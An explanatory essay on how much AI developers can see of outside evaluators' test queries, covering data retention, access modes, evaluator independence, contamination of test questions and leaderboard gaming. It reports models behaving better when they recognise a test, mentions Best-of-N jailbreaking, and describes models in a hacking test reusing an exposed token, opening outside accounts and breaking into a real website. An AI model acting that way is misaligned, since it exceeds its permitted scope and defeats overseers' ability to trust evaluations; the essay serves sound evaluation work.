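# Developer visibility into evaluators' queries and the independence of external AI evaluation

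## What a developer can see when outsiders test its model

In an external evaluation, outside evaluators examine an AI model or the practices of the company that built it, called the developer. Most external evaluations cover frontier models, the most capable ones at the time. Evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether its safeguards withstand a determined attack. Developers use the results when they decide on a release, and governments and customers use them to judge that decision.

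Few organisations do this work. METR, a nonprofit, measures how far models can carry out AI research and other long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. SecureBio focuses on biological risk. The British and American governments test models through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, says outside evaluators can check the developer's own tests, run different tests using their own methods, or provide expertise that the developer lacks. Whether the developer can see the questions matters most when evaluators use their own methods, because the aim is then a result that the developer did not influence.

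Evaluators have done most of this testing through the developer's API, the interface through which outside software sends text to a model on the developer's servers and receives its answers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, attribute this arrangement to the value of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. When they wrote, leading models already cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without its developer. Developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators send questions to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that evaluators often get only this "black-box" access, with no view of what happens inside the model.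 Developers also have bargaining power, because evaluations have mostly been voluntary and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse them without penalty.

### The path of one question

Suppose an evaluator has 500 unpublished multiple-choice questions about laboratory virology and wants to know how often a new model gets them right. The model's answers vary from run to run, so the evaluator asks each question ten times, for a total of 5,000 requests.

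A short program on the evaluator's machine takes a question from a file, adds instructions on how to answer, and sends both as one message. The correct answer and the scoring code can stay on that machine, but the evaluator can easily reveal them. If a second model on the developer's servers marks the answers, the developer also receives the marking scheme. Material stored in OpenAI's hosted evaluation tool stays on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes it. An instruction to return one letter and a confidence figure also shows roughly how the scoring works. OpenAI counts a "structured output schema" of this kind as system data, separate from customer content.

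Encryption protects the message from eavesdroppers as it crosses the internet, but only until it reaches the developer's systems. Those systems check the account key, a secret string that identifies the customer. The developer can then attach an account name, a billing record and a network address to the question. The May 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* listed authentication details, IP addresses and device identifiers among the data that the company might collect from paying customers. Sales, support and billing staff ordinarily work with account records, so more people are likely to learn that an evaluator such as METR has begun a test than to see any of the test's questions.

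The requests next reach the rate limiter, which counts each account's requests and tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and holds back whatever exceeds the cap. The limiter doesn't need to interpret the questions, but its counts can still reveal how a test is structured. If an evaluator sends five hundred clusters of ten requests, and all the requests in a cluster are the same length, the developer can tell that the test has five hundred questions, each asked ten times. The request times also show when the evaluator started and whether they came back to rerun part of the test. Engineers who keep the service running would normally see figures like these.

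The misuse filters are classifiers, programs that score the content of queries for signs of forbidden use, and their scores become part of the record. In dangerous-capability testing, a hard virology question looks much like a request from someone who wants to make a pathogen. The questions an evaluator most wants to protect are therefore also the most likely to trigger a filter, which is typically what brings in human reviewers. Repetition can look suspicious too. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "Best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. An evaluator testing whether safeguards hold may do the same. Besides review, the consequences can include restrictions on the account, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists usage limits, suspension and closure among the company's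 possible responses.

A question that passes the filters reaches the model server. The model can compute only on readable text, so an ordinary server holds the question in plain form whatever the contract says, and engineers with enough privileges could in principle copy it. A secure enclave is the exception, because its hardware encrypts the memory even against the machine's operator. The developer also decides which version of the model answers, and the evaluator usually has only a version name to identify it. Temporary copies can remain on the server. OpenAI, for example, may hold an encrypted intermediate form of the prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests that begin the same way.

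The answer then goes back to the evaluator, and the developer's systems can record the prompt, the response, the account, the time and the classifier scores in the query log. Anyone with the full log for the virology test has all 500 questions and all 5,000 answers. If a virologist supplied the correct letters, they could work out the model's score before the evaluator does.

### How long the record lasts

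OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish retention terms for ordinary customers. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model usually works under an individual contract, so the published terms are best read as the starting point for a negotiation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the public rarely sees these contracts. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets out its general rule, and Google has separate terms for models rented through Google Cloud. The figures for the Gemini API, Google's more direct route to its models, date from February 2026.

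| Service | How long prompts and answers stay | Exceptions and flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI's services or third parties from harm |
| Anthropic API, general rule | Up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable and Mythos models | 30 days, compulsory | Flagged content up to 2 years |
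| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | Authorised staff may read flagged content |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No abuse log unless a filter raises an alarm | Flagged prompts up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos, OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | Up to 30 days | Authorised staff may read flagged prompts |

On Google Cloud, an organisation with a negotiated master agreement is exempt by default from abuse logging for most Google models, while a small nonprofit that accepted the standard online terms is not. Renting a model through a cloud company does not reliably keep an evaluator's queries from the developer. Google requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on its platform to share the retained data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, although Anthropic describes that data as staying in the cloud company's environment. Anthropic's documents also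 differ slightly on retention, so an evaluator would benefit from getting the period in writing. The general rule allows up to 30 days, whereas *API and data retention* describes conversation content as not retained by default outside the Fable and Mythos families.

Customers with secrets usually ask for zero data retention, a promise not to store the content of queries and answers after processing. All three companies offer it in some form, with exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged content for up to two years. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the promise doesn't cover batch processing, a natural way to send thousands of test questions. Metadata can also be kept. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the company still records token counts and response times for OpenAI's models. These are enough to reconstruct the outline of the virology test,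 but none of its questions.

The largest gap concerns the models that evaluators most want to test. Anthropic does not offer zero data retention for its Fable and Mythos models without express authorisation. OpenAI, by contrast, committed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keeping zero data retention available for its strongest models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across many requests and staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI still reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a given customer for a given model. If it does so to investigate severe risks, its staff may read the content that classifiers flag.

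### What a developer can see and what it undertakes to look at

Developers place all of these limits on themselves. The content passes through the developer's servers in every case, and the terms govern what the developer stores afterwards and who may read it. Some of the limits are fairly strict. Anthropic states that by default none of its personnel can read retained conversations, that only a small set of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log records every access. Google confines human review to authorised employees working through an internal platform. OpenAI's new system relies on encryption keys that the customer holds and OpenAI's staff do not, which is a firmer barrier than a staff rule.

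An evaluator can check very little of this from outside. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether developers apply zero data retention to external evaluations, and whether anyone could verify that they had kept a promise to do so. Developers may well keep their word, and nothing in the published terms suggests otherwise. But evaluators usually have to rely on a contract clause for assurance that nobody looked at their queries.

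The rules address the fears of an API customer such as a bank, which doesn't want its records to leak or end up in training data. An evaluator also fears that the developer will learn what is in the test, and this can happen without anyone breaking the rules. For example, an approved reviewer on the developer's staff who opens a flagged virology question and decides it is harmless has still read a test item.

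All three companies promise not to train on paid API traffic unless the customer agrees. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a Contributor Tier that takes up to half off the price of tokens in exchange for permission to use the data to improve Google's products and models. An evaluator on a tight budget who accepts the discount therefore allows Google to use the test questions for that purpose.

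Developers have reason to monitor evaluators. They need to know that evaluators stay within agreed limits and keep what they learn confidential. Bucknall and colleagues call the problem of protecting both sides' secrets at once "mutual privacy".

### Six ways to reach a model

How much the developer can see of the path described above depends on the access mode, which is how an evaluator reaches the model.

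- A public account is one that any customer could open. The evaluator tests the released model with its ordinary safeguards and rate limits, and the developer holds the content but may not realise that it is a test. Nothing is available this way before release.
- A named evaluator account is one that the developer issues to a known evaluator, often before release. It may come with higher rate limits, free usage or a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Every query arrives with the evaluator's name on it.
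- On-site work, or embedded assessment, gives evaluators employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for METR, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay by staff of Transluce, another evaluator. The evaluators see far more than an API would show them, and they do much of their work where the developer can observe it.
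- A secure enclave holds the model and the questions together in encrypted memory. The developer does not see the questions and the evaluator does not see the weights. Bucknall and colleagues knew of only a proof of concept, which ran a standard benchmark and required the developer to disclose the model's architecture.
- A neutral intermediary is a third organisation that both sides trust with full sight of the evaluation. It checks what each side needs to have checked and passes on only what they have agreed. The developer has to give up some control to it.
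- A copy of the weights lets the evaluator run the model on its own machines, where the developer sees no queries at all. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public. For a proprietary model it means handing over the thing the developer guards most closely.

### Three parts of independence

People usually discuss an evaluator's independence in terms of money and connections. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out ownership by a developer, other significant business with it, and any payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Ties to groups other than the developer can draw criticism too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism,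 a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk.

An evaluator with no such ties can still lack independence in practice if it has little say over its own test. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence "the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that draw on non-public information.

Control over what is tested covers the choice of questions, methods and model version. A developer limits evaluators' control when a contract lists the permitted topics, when a filter blocks a question, or when the developer offers only a version with all its safeguards switched on.

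A developer controls when outsiders can test its model by setting the test window, which is the period of access, and how much they can test by setting the rate limit. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators generally get days of access when they might want weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently, outside tests often came only at the end of development, shortly before public release.

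An evaluator's control over what it publishes covers both its findings and the conditions under which it reached them. Brundage and colleagues point out that without this control, readers cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), on a four-month project inside OpenAI, describes the evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work in public as an essential part of the agreement.

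An evaluator can have one of these three parts and lack the others. A researcher with a public account chooses the questions and dates and can publish without anyone's approval, but can test only what the developer has already released. A team on site may study a model still in training but then have to negotiate over what it can publish. The query log matters to all three parts because it helps the developer decide how to use powers it already has. A developer that watches a test in progress could tighten a filter halfway through, decline to extend the testing window once the results turn bad, or prepare its rebuttal before the evaluator has finished writing.

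### When the developer knows and when the model can tell

A developer learns of a test from the contract, the account name and the schedule. The model may also infer that it is being tested, but only from the text and tools it is given. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it is separate from the developer's knowledge of the test.

Bucknall and colleagues compare cheating on AI evaluations to Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Regulators had physical possession of the cars, so Volkswagen had to build test detection into the vehicle. Its software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect official tests, and weakened the emission controls when no test was in progress. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows about every test and keeps control of the system throughout. Its staff could simply connect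 the evaluator's account to a better-behaved version of the model. The researchers raise this as a possibility and report no case of it.

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would elsewhere, without any decision by the developer. Apollo Research counts this evaluation awareness among the main limits of tests on finished models. A secure enclave could hide all 500 virology questions from the developer's staff, but it would not prevent this problem, because the model would still receive 500 multiple-choice questions that look like an exam. The evaluator could rewrite them as ordinary emails between laboratory colleagues, and the model might then answer as it would in ordinary use. However, if the evaluator sends those emails through an account in its own name, the developer still knows they are test questions.

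## Deciding what to hide from the developer and what to show it

An evaluator that hides everything from the developer will be able to do little testing. The developer has to know whom it is giving access to, and some tests require it to switch off safeguards, which it won't do for a stranger who hasn't explained why. It is more useful to list what each side wants to keep secret and what it needs from the other, and then see where these conflict.

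### Secrets and needs

Bucknall and colleagues define this collision with sets, using M (model owner) for the developer and E for the evaluator. P_M is what the developer knows and wants to keep from the evaluator, and P_E is what the evaluator knows and wants to keep from the developer. R_E is what the evaluator requires from the developer to do the evaluation, and R_M is what the developer requires from the evaluator. The sets can include facts, access to a model or dataset, and assurances, such as that the other side is keeping a promise.

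If P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, the evaluator needs something that the developer wants to keep private. If P_E ∩ R_M is not empty, the developer needs something that the evaluator wants to keep private. Either overlap is a privacy problem, and the two together make a mutual privacy problem. (The paper's explanation of P_M ∩ R_E in words has the two parties the wrong way round. The symbols are right.)

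The 500 virology questions from the previous section show how this works. Such tests are routine. SecureBio ran its Virology Capabilities Test on GPT-5, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that organisations working on biological risk tested models both with and without safeguards. For a test of this kind, the lists might look like this:

| | Wants to keep private | Needs from the other side |
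|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture and training methods; training data; any version without safeguards; how the safeguards work | Assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed subjects; assurance that it protects its account and the model's answers |
| Evaluator | The questions, the correct answers and the scoring scheme | The exact version under test; a version without safeguards; the probability the model gives to each answer; whether the training data held similar questions |

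The evaluator needs several things that the developer wants to protect. One is a version of the model without safeguards, which would show what the model could do for someone who got past them, but which the developer doesn't want to leak. Another is the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. If the model answers without reasoning first, these could spare the evaluator from asking every question ten times, but outsiders can also use them to work out details of the model's architecture. Bucknall and colleagues think a legal agreement could plausibly deal with that risk. Telling the evaluator which version it is testing should be easier still, because an arbitrary serial number would identify the version without revealing anything else about it.

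The developer needs to know that the evaluator is behaving as agreed and keeping its systems secure, but it doesn't need to know the evaluator's questions. Bucknall and colleagues accept this, but point out that the easiest way for a developer to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator at work, which reveals the questions. The evaluator's privacy therefore depends on how the developer gets its assurance. When a developer asks to monitor a test, the evaluator can ask what the developer wants to establish and whether it could do so without seeing the questions.

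### Why the evaluator's secrets get less protection

Bucknall and colleagues argue that current practice protects the developer's secrets but neglects the evaluator's. In their view, evaluators also have secrets worth protecting. Questions that end up in training data no longer measure what a model can do, and questions about pathogens or hacking may be dangerous in themselves. A developer that knows how the evaluator keeps score can also raise the score without improving the model. For example, if an evaluator measures only the share of dangerous virology requests that a filter blocks, a developer that knows this could get a top score by making the filter block nearly everything, including requests from ordinary biologists.

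Because evaluators test through the API and have little bargaining power, as described in the previous section, they have only the developer's word that it does not record their questions. Some have responded by holding material back. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of problems and kept their fully private set away from the API.

Finally, Bucknall and colleagues find the same imbalance in proposals for better arrangements. Under one, the developer would read and approve all the evaluator's code. Two others rely on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs, but both assume that the developer sees the whole audit.

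Other work on the security of evaluations bears them out. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, say that safeguards should protect evaluators too, but they put the threats of model theft, manipulation and data extraction first. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators and developers' staff, for a project that Google supported. Their seven categories of security risk include model theft, stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose, but not the possibility that a developer learns what is in the test.

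In excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements with outside testers, confidential information includes the tester's "Work Product" and anything an unreleased model produces, but not material the tester already held. An evaluator who writes new questions for the job should therefore check whether the contract makes them the developer's confidential information.

Evaluators also contribute to the imbalance. METR restricts information about an unreleased model to the researchers who work on it, who refer to it only by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR shares its own methods and tasks more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work. That is reasonable for an organisation that wants others to check and reuse its methods, and it leaves METR with fewer secrets to protect than an evaluator with a private set of virology questions.

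Since Bucknall and colleagues wrote, OpenAI has said that it provided zero data retention for outside tests of GPT-5 "where needed", although evaluators still can't verify this. More significantly, OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside secure enclaves, in which Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses and the evaluators could not see the weights. Mutual privacy is achievable for at least one commercial model, though ordinary API tests are as exposed as before.

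### The developer's reasons for watching

It is still reasonable for the developer to want to watch. Developers often relax their rules for evaluators, and may promise not to penalise them for queries that would get an ordinary customer banned. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer could check afterwards whether an evaluator kept to the agreed limits, but may want to know during the test.

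Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show why. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models reached real systems during outside tests of their hacking ability. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked models to break into a simulated network. The models had internet access so that they could download tools, and the developer's cyber-misuse classifiers were switched off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had left exposed, and opened accounts with outside internet services. In a separate test by the security firm Irregular, a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website.

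The evaluators found and reported both problems. UK AISI began its test on 25 July, noticed the activity three days later, contained it within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after noticing it. The models' commands came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring there could in principle have caught the activity sooner. OpenAI has said it will review how it agrees on monitoring and stop conditions with evaluators.

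I would not stretch these incidents to cover every test.

They involved models that could act on the outside world, whereas a model that answers a multiple-choice virology question can only return a letter. The case for live monitoring is much stronger when the model has tools and an internet connection. But UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute's security team spotted unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, so even then the text of the questions was not what revealed the problem.

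Developers also worry about who is using the evaluator's account. An account with access to an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, is worth stealing. A thief could use it to do harm directly, or to collect answers in bulk and train a rival model on them. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft through ordinary queries as medium and that of someone bypassing the safeguards as high. Their recommended controls include logging sessions, reviewing query patterns and watching for anomalies. They also include hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically, which reveal nothing about the test to the developer.

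### Helping the evaluator run a better test

A developer may also want to see a test because the developer could help improve it. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes an audit of its models by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team is now METR. ARC tested for dangerous abilities, such as acquiring resources or self-copying, and kept some details of its approach from Anthropic to protect the test. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped ARC do better at finding concerning behaviour if it had known more about the approach. Getting a model to perform near its limits is difficult, and most people who know how to do it work at AI companies.

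This is a serious objection, because a test whose set-up fails to draw out a dangerous ability can make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the limit on how much text the model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit.

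Bucknall and colleagues concede that the developer will often know best how to test its own model, but they say it can share this knowledge without seeing the test, by giving evaluators more access and information. They accept that evaluators might waste some effort rediscovering what the developer already knew, but think the added independence may well be worth it.

Anthropic's own article gives another example. HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford researchers, questioned every company's models in the same way. Anthropic had trained its Claude models at the time to work with a particular conversation format, which HELM did not use, so their results were misleading. To correct this, HELM's researchers needed to know the format and be willing to use it, but Anthropic did not need to see their questions. OpenAI now gives evaluators specific advice on getting the best performance from its models,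 and lets some evaluators read the models' reasoning where a test requires it.

But general advice will not catch every fault. A question's answer key may be wrong, or the model may reasonably read the wording another way, and OpenAI considers broken test items common enough to be a standard risk. The developer can't point out a bad question it has never seen. An evaluator could catch some of these faults by giving the developer a few practice questions, written in the same style and never used for scoring. It could also ask outside virologists to check the real ones. To address the wider worry that secret tests escape scrutiny, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, and that evaluators could be more open about tests in less sensitive fields.

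### The stolen key at METR

An incident at METR helps show how much a developer needs to see to catch someone who steals an API key. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had put the server's control page on the public internet behind a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written code silently switched the login off. An attacker found the page, asked one of the agents for its API key, and set up lasting access to the server.

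The key gave access to METR's general account, which could use public models but not unreleased ones. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. The developer, which METR does not name, had given METR the credits for free.

METR gives three reasons for not noticing. Its evaluations regularly use huge amounts of text and produce odd rate-limit errors, many of them spurious, so its staff were used to both. Its internal dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all users. METR also wasn't paying, so no bill or budget would have stopped the spending, and it could not set a limit on that kind of key.

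METR eventually realised that the surge was not part of any evaluation, traced it to the server and alerted the developer. It does not report what the developer had seen, or whether anyone there was already suspicious. Several AI companies read the post before publication, and METR made minor changes to the wording in response.

The theft came to light only when someone at METR compared usage volume with the work METR was actually doing. The developer presumably had the usage totals from its rate limiter, but without METR's schedule it would have struggled to tell a theft from a large evaluation. If METR had sent the developer a forecast of its daily usage, either side could have set an alarm for usage well above the forecast, without reading any queries.

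A more patient thief could have kept usage below the forecast. The developer might then have noticed requests from an unfamiliar network address, but this attacker had access to the researcher's server and could have sent them from there. In that case, the content of the queries might be the only clue. This is a reason to accept closer monitoring of accounts with access to dangerous or unreleased models, preferably by software that raises an alert without showing the text to staff. For an account limited to public models, a spending cap and a usage alarm would have contained most of the damage. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and now monitors its keys for unusual use.

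In a second incident, in May 2026, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models were probing METR's public systems. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to reach unpublished evaluation data, including some output from sensitive models that METR had put in the database by mistake. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had exploited it. A developer could not have detected this risk by reading METR's queries, and would learn more about such leaks from a security audit of the evaluator and a duty to report breaches.

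### What to show, summarise and hide

For a test like the virology one, run through a named account, these considerations suggest the following division.

| Item | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who the evaluators are, and an emergency contact | Show | The developer can vet them and can ask about odd activity at once |
| Test dates and expected daily usage | Show | Either side can spot a stolen key from the volume |
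| Permitted subjects and forbidden actions | Show | Both sides need the same limits |
| Security measures and any breach | Show | The developer's secrets are at stake too |
| A dangerous ability found during the test | Show promptly, without the test items if possible | The developer may need to act before release |
| Question format | Show in summary, with a few practice questions | The developer can advise on how to prompt the model |
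| Refusals and technical errors | Show in summary, as counts by type | The developer can fix a filter or fault that is spoiling the test |
| Methods | Show in summary first, in detail with the final report | Readers need the detail, but early disclosure makes the test easier to game |
| Scores while the test is running | Hide | The developer could change the conditions in response |
| Questions, correct answers and scoring scheme | Hide | They could enter training data, help someone do harm or show how to raise the score |
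| Reserve questions that no model has seen | Hide, and keep off the API | They are the fallback if the other questions leak |

Over an ordinary API, the questions reach the developer's servers, but the evaluator can keep the answers and the scoring scheme on its own machine. Keeping these private is worthwhile even when the questions are exposed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, says that evaluators can reduce the risk of contamination by keeping questions, answers or both private.

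The division also assumes that the developer's staff are not under suspicion. If a test is meant to find out whether the company's leaders have tampered with a model, the test dates and the evaluator's name may need as much protection as the questions.

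## Keeping test questions out of training

If a developer keeps a copy of the 500 virology questions and a later model is trained on it, that model's score on them no longer shows how much virology it knows. Researchers use the term "contamination" when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data.

### How a query log could improve a score

Test questions could enter training data by accident. Developers train models partly on conversations with users, where their terms allow it, and these can include an evaluator's questions. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Of 212 relevant papers, 90 had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms let OpenAI train on conversations, instead of the API, whose terms did not. Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7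 million test items from 263 datasets. OpenAI could have trained on these items, but the review does not show that it did.

A developer would have difficulty removing such material. Evaluators put instructions around their questions and sometimes reword the questions, so a search for exact copies misses many. An evaluator that keeps its questions secret also can't give the developer a list of what to remove. The developer could still exclude everything sent from a named evaluator's account, which is one advantage of testing under the evaluator's own name.

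Developers now promise not to train on paid API traffic without permission, so accidental training on test questions would probably involve a mistake, such as a wrong account setting. The evaluator could also make the mistake. Balloccu and colleagues note that researchers rarely report how they drafted their prompts and may still draft them on a chatbot's website. A virologist who pastes a draft question into a free chatbot to check the wording may leak it before the test begins.

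A developer could also train on the questions deliberately. If the evaluator hasn't shared the correct answers, the log contains only the questions and the model's attempts, but the developer could pay virologists or use a stronger model to answer the questions.

A third possibility is that the developer imitates the questions without copying them. Suppose its staff read 50 of the questions and notice that most describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. They could commission thousands of new questions of that kind and train on those. If they also knew that the evaluator deducted marks for wrong answers, they could train the model to decline to answer whenever it was unsure. A search of the training data for the evaluator's questions would find nothing. It is hard to say where imitation becomes cheating, because a model trained on thousands of failed experiments may really get better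 at diagnosing them.

Finally, the developer could use the log without any training, by testing several candidate versions of its next model on the logged questions and releasing the one that did best.

Whether more correct answers help a developer depends on the test. They help a company advertise its model's reasoning, but in a test of dangerous knowledge they make the model look more dangerous, so accidental contamination would produce a false alarm. A developer that wanted its model to look safe would instead train it to refuse or fail the questions the developer had seen. The evaluator would then see the model refuse all 500 questions, but someone who asked about the same techniques in other words might still get help.

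### Learning what a test looks like

Training on test questions could also increase a model's evaluation awareness. If training often uses an evaluator's format, such as five lettered options and a request for one letter, and rewards careful behaviour in that format, the model could learn to be careful there and less careful elsewhere. Writing new questions in the same format would not solve this problem.

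Some evidence suggests that models learn the format of well-known tests. In ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, people see grids of coloured squares, while language models usually receive the same grids as numbers. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of results from the foundation that runs the test, reports that models used the correct colours although no one had mentioned them. This suggests that the models had seen ARC material in training, but they could have got it from the many public ARC puzzles rather than from a query log. The report also doesn't show that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test. Knowing a test's format may plausibly lead a model to behave better in it, but the contamination studies described below did not measure this.

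### How much contamination raises a score

The cleanest way to measure the effect of contamination is to put test questions into the training data on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

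Models trained on up to about 10 copies of the test solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The researchers then tried two altered versions of the test, one with reworded problems and one with different numbers. Every model they checked scored close to zero on both, as the uncontaminated models did. The contaminated models had memorised solutions without learning mathematics they could use on other problems.

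Cross entropy, a finer measure, showed an effect much earlier. It measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The researchers fitted a curve to the uncontaminated models' results to estimate the lowest cross entropy such models could reach on the MATH solutions with unlimited computing power. With a single copy of the test in the training data, almost all the models they trained got below that limit. A leak can therefore leave a clear statistical trace before it changes the number of correct answers. An evaluator needs the model's probabilities to look for that trace, but APIs often don't provide them.

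These models were very small by current standards, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn against applying their thresholds to frontier models. For their largest model, 100 copies of the test made up roughly 2% of the training text. A log of 5,000 virology requests would be a tiny fraction of the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a frontier model's training. The researchers also found that more training on fresh text weakened the effect of the copies.

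I would therefore worry more about a log used in fine-tuning than about one that slips into pretraining. Fine-tuning is a later stage in which developers train on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, so a few thousand questions can be a noticeable share of the data. The virology test is also easier to memorise than MATH because each answer is a single letter. A model reciting a long solution can go wrong at any word, and in the experiment contaminated models did worse on problems with longer solutions, especially when the software picked their words with more randomness.

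Earlier researchers had also contaminated models on purpose, though mostly with classification and multiple-choice tests. Others have looked for signs of contamination in models they did not train themselves. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 31 models with public weights. They compared how well each model predicted the text of two mathematics tests with how well it predicted paraphrases of them, since a model trained on the original text should predict it better. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly completed every sampled five-token sequence in 223 practice problems from one of the tests.

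About half the models seemed to have trained on material from the two tests, mainly the practice problems that come with each test and that anyone may train on. Xu and colleagues call that acceptable if the developer discloses it. They also found signs that some models had seen the actual test problems, including 25 for Qwen-1.8B. Later papers tend to summarise these results more broadly, as evidence of leaks in about half the models.

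### Unequal access at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is the best-studied case of developers receiving test questions through their own APIs. Visitors to this public website type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Companies use the resulting ranking in their publicity. A developer that serves its own model to the site receives every prompt sent to that model, as it would from any other customer.

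In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the prompts and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights together received 29.7%. The shares differed partly because the site showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up. A company whose model ran on somebody else's servers could ask the site for only 20% of the data involving that model.

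To measure how much training on Arena data helped, the researchers fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter model three times, each time with a different share of that data. They then compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check whether the model had improved beyond Arena prompts.

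| Arena share of fine-tuning data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became twice as likely to win on Arena prompts but no better at MMLU. Some of the gain may have come from prompts it had already seen, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. But most were new, so the model probably learned what Arena visitors tend to ask and what kind of answer wins. An evaluator whose questions all follow one pattern faces the same risk. Singh and colleagues add that a developer could benefit without training on the prompts, for instance by using them to decide how much mathematics or code to include in its training data.

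They also documented selective publication. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on the site, which did not require companies to publish every result. Publishing only the best result can raise a company's score through luck alone. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though that gap may reflect luck as well as any real difference.

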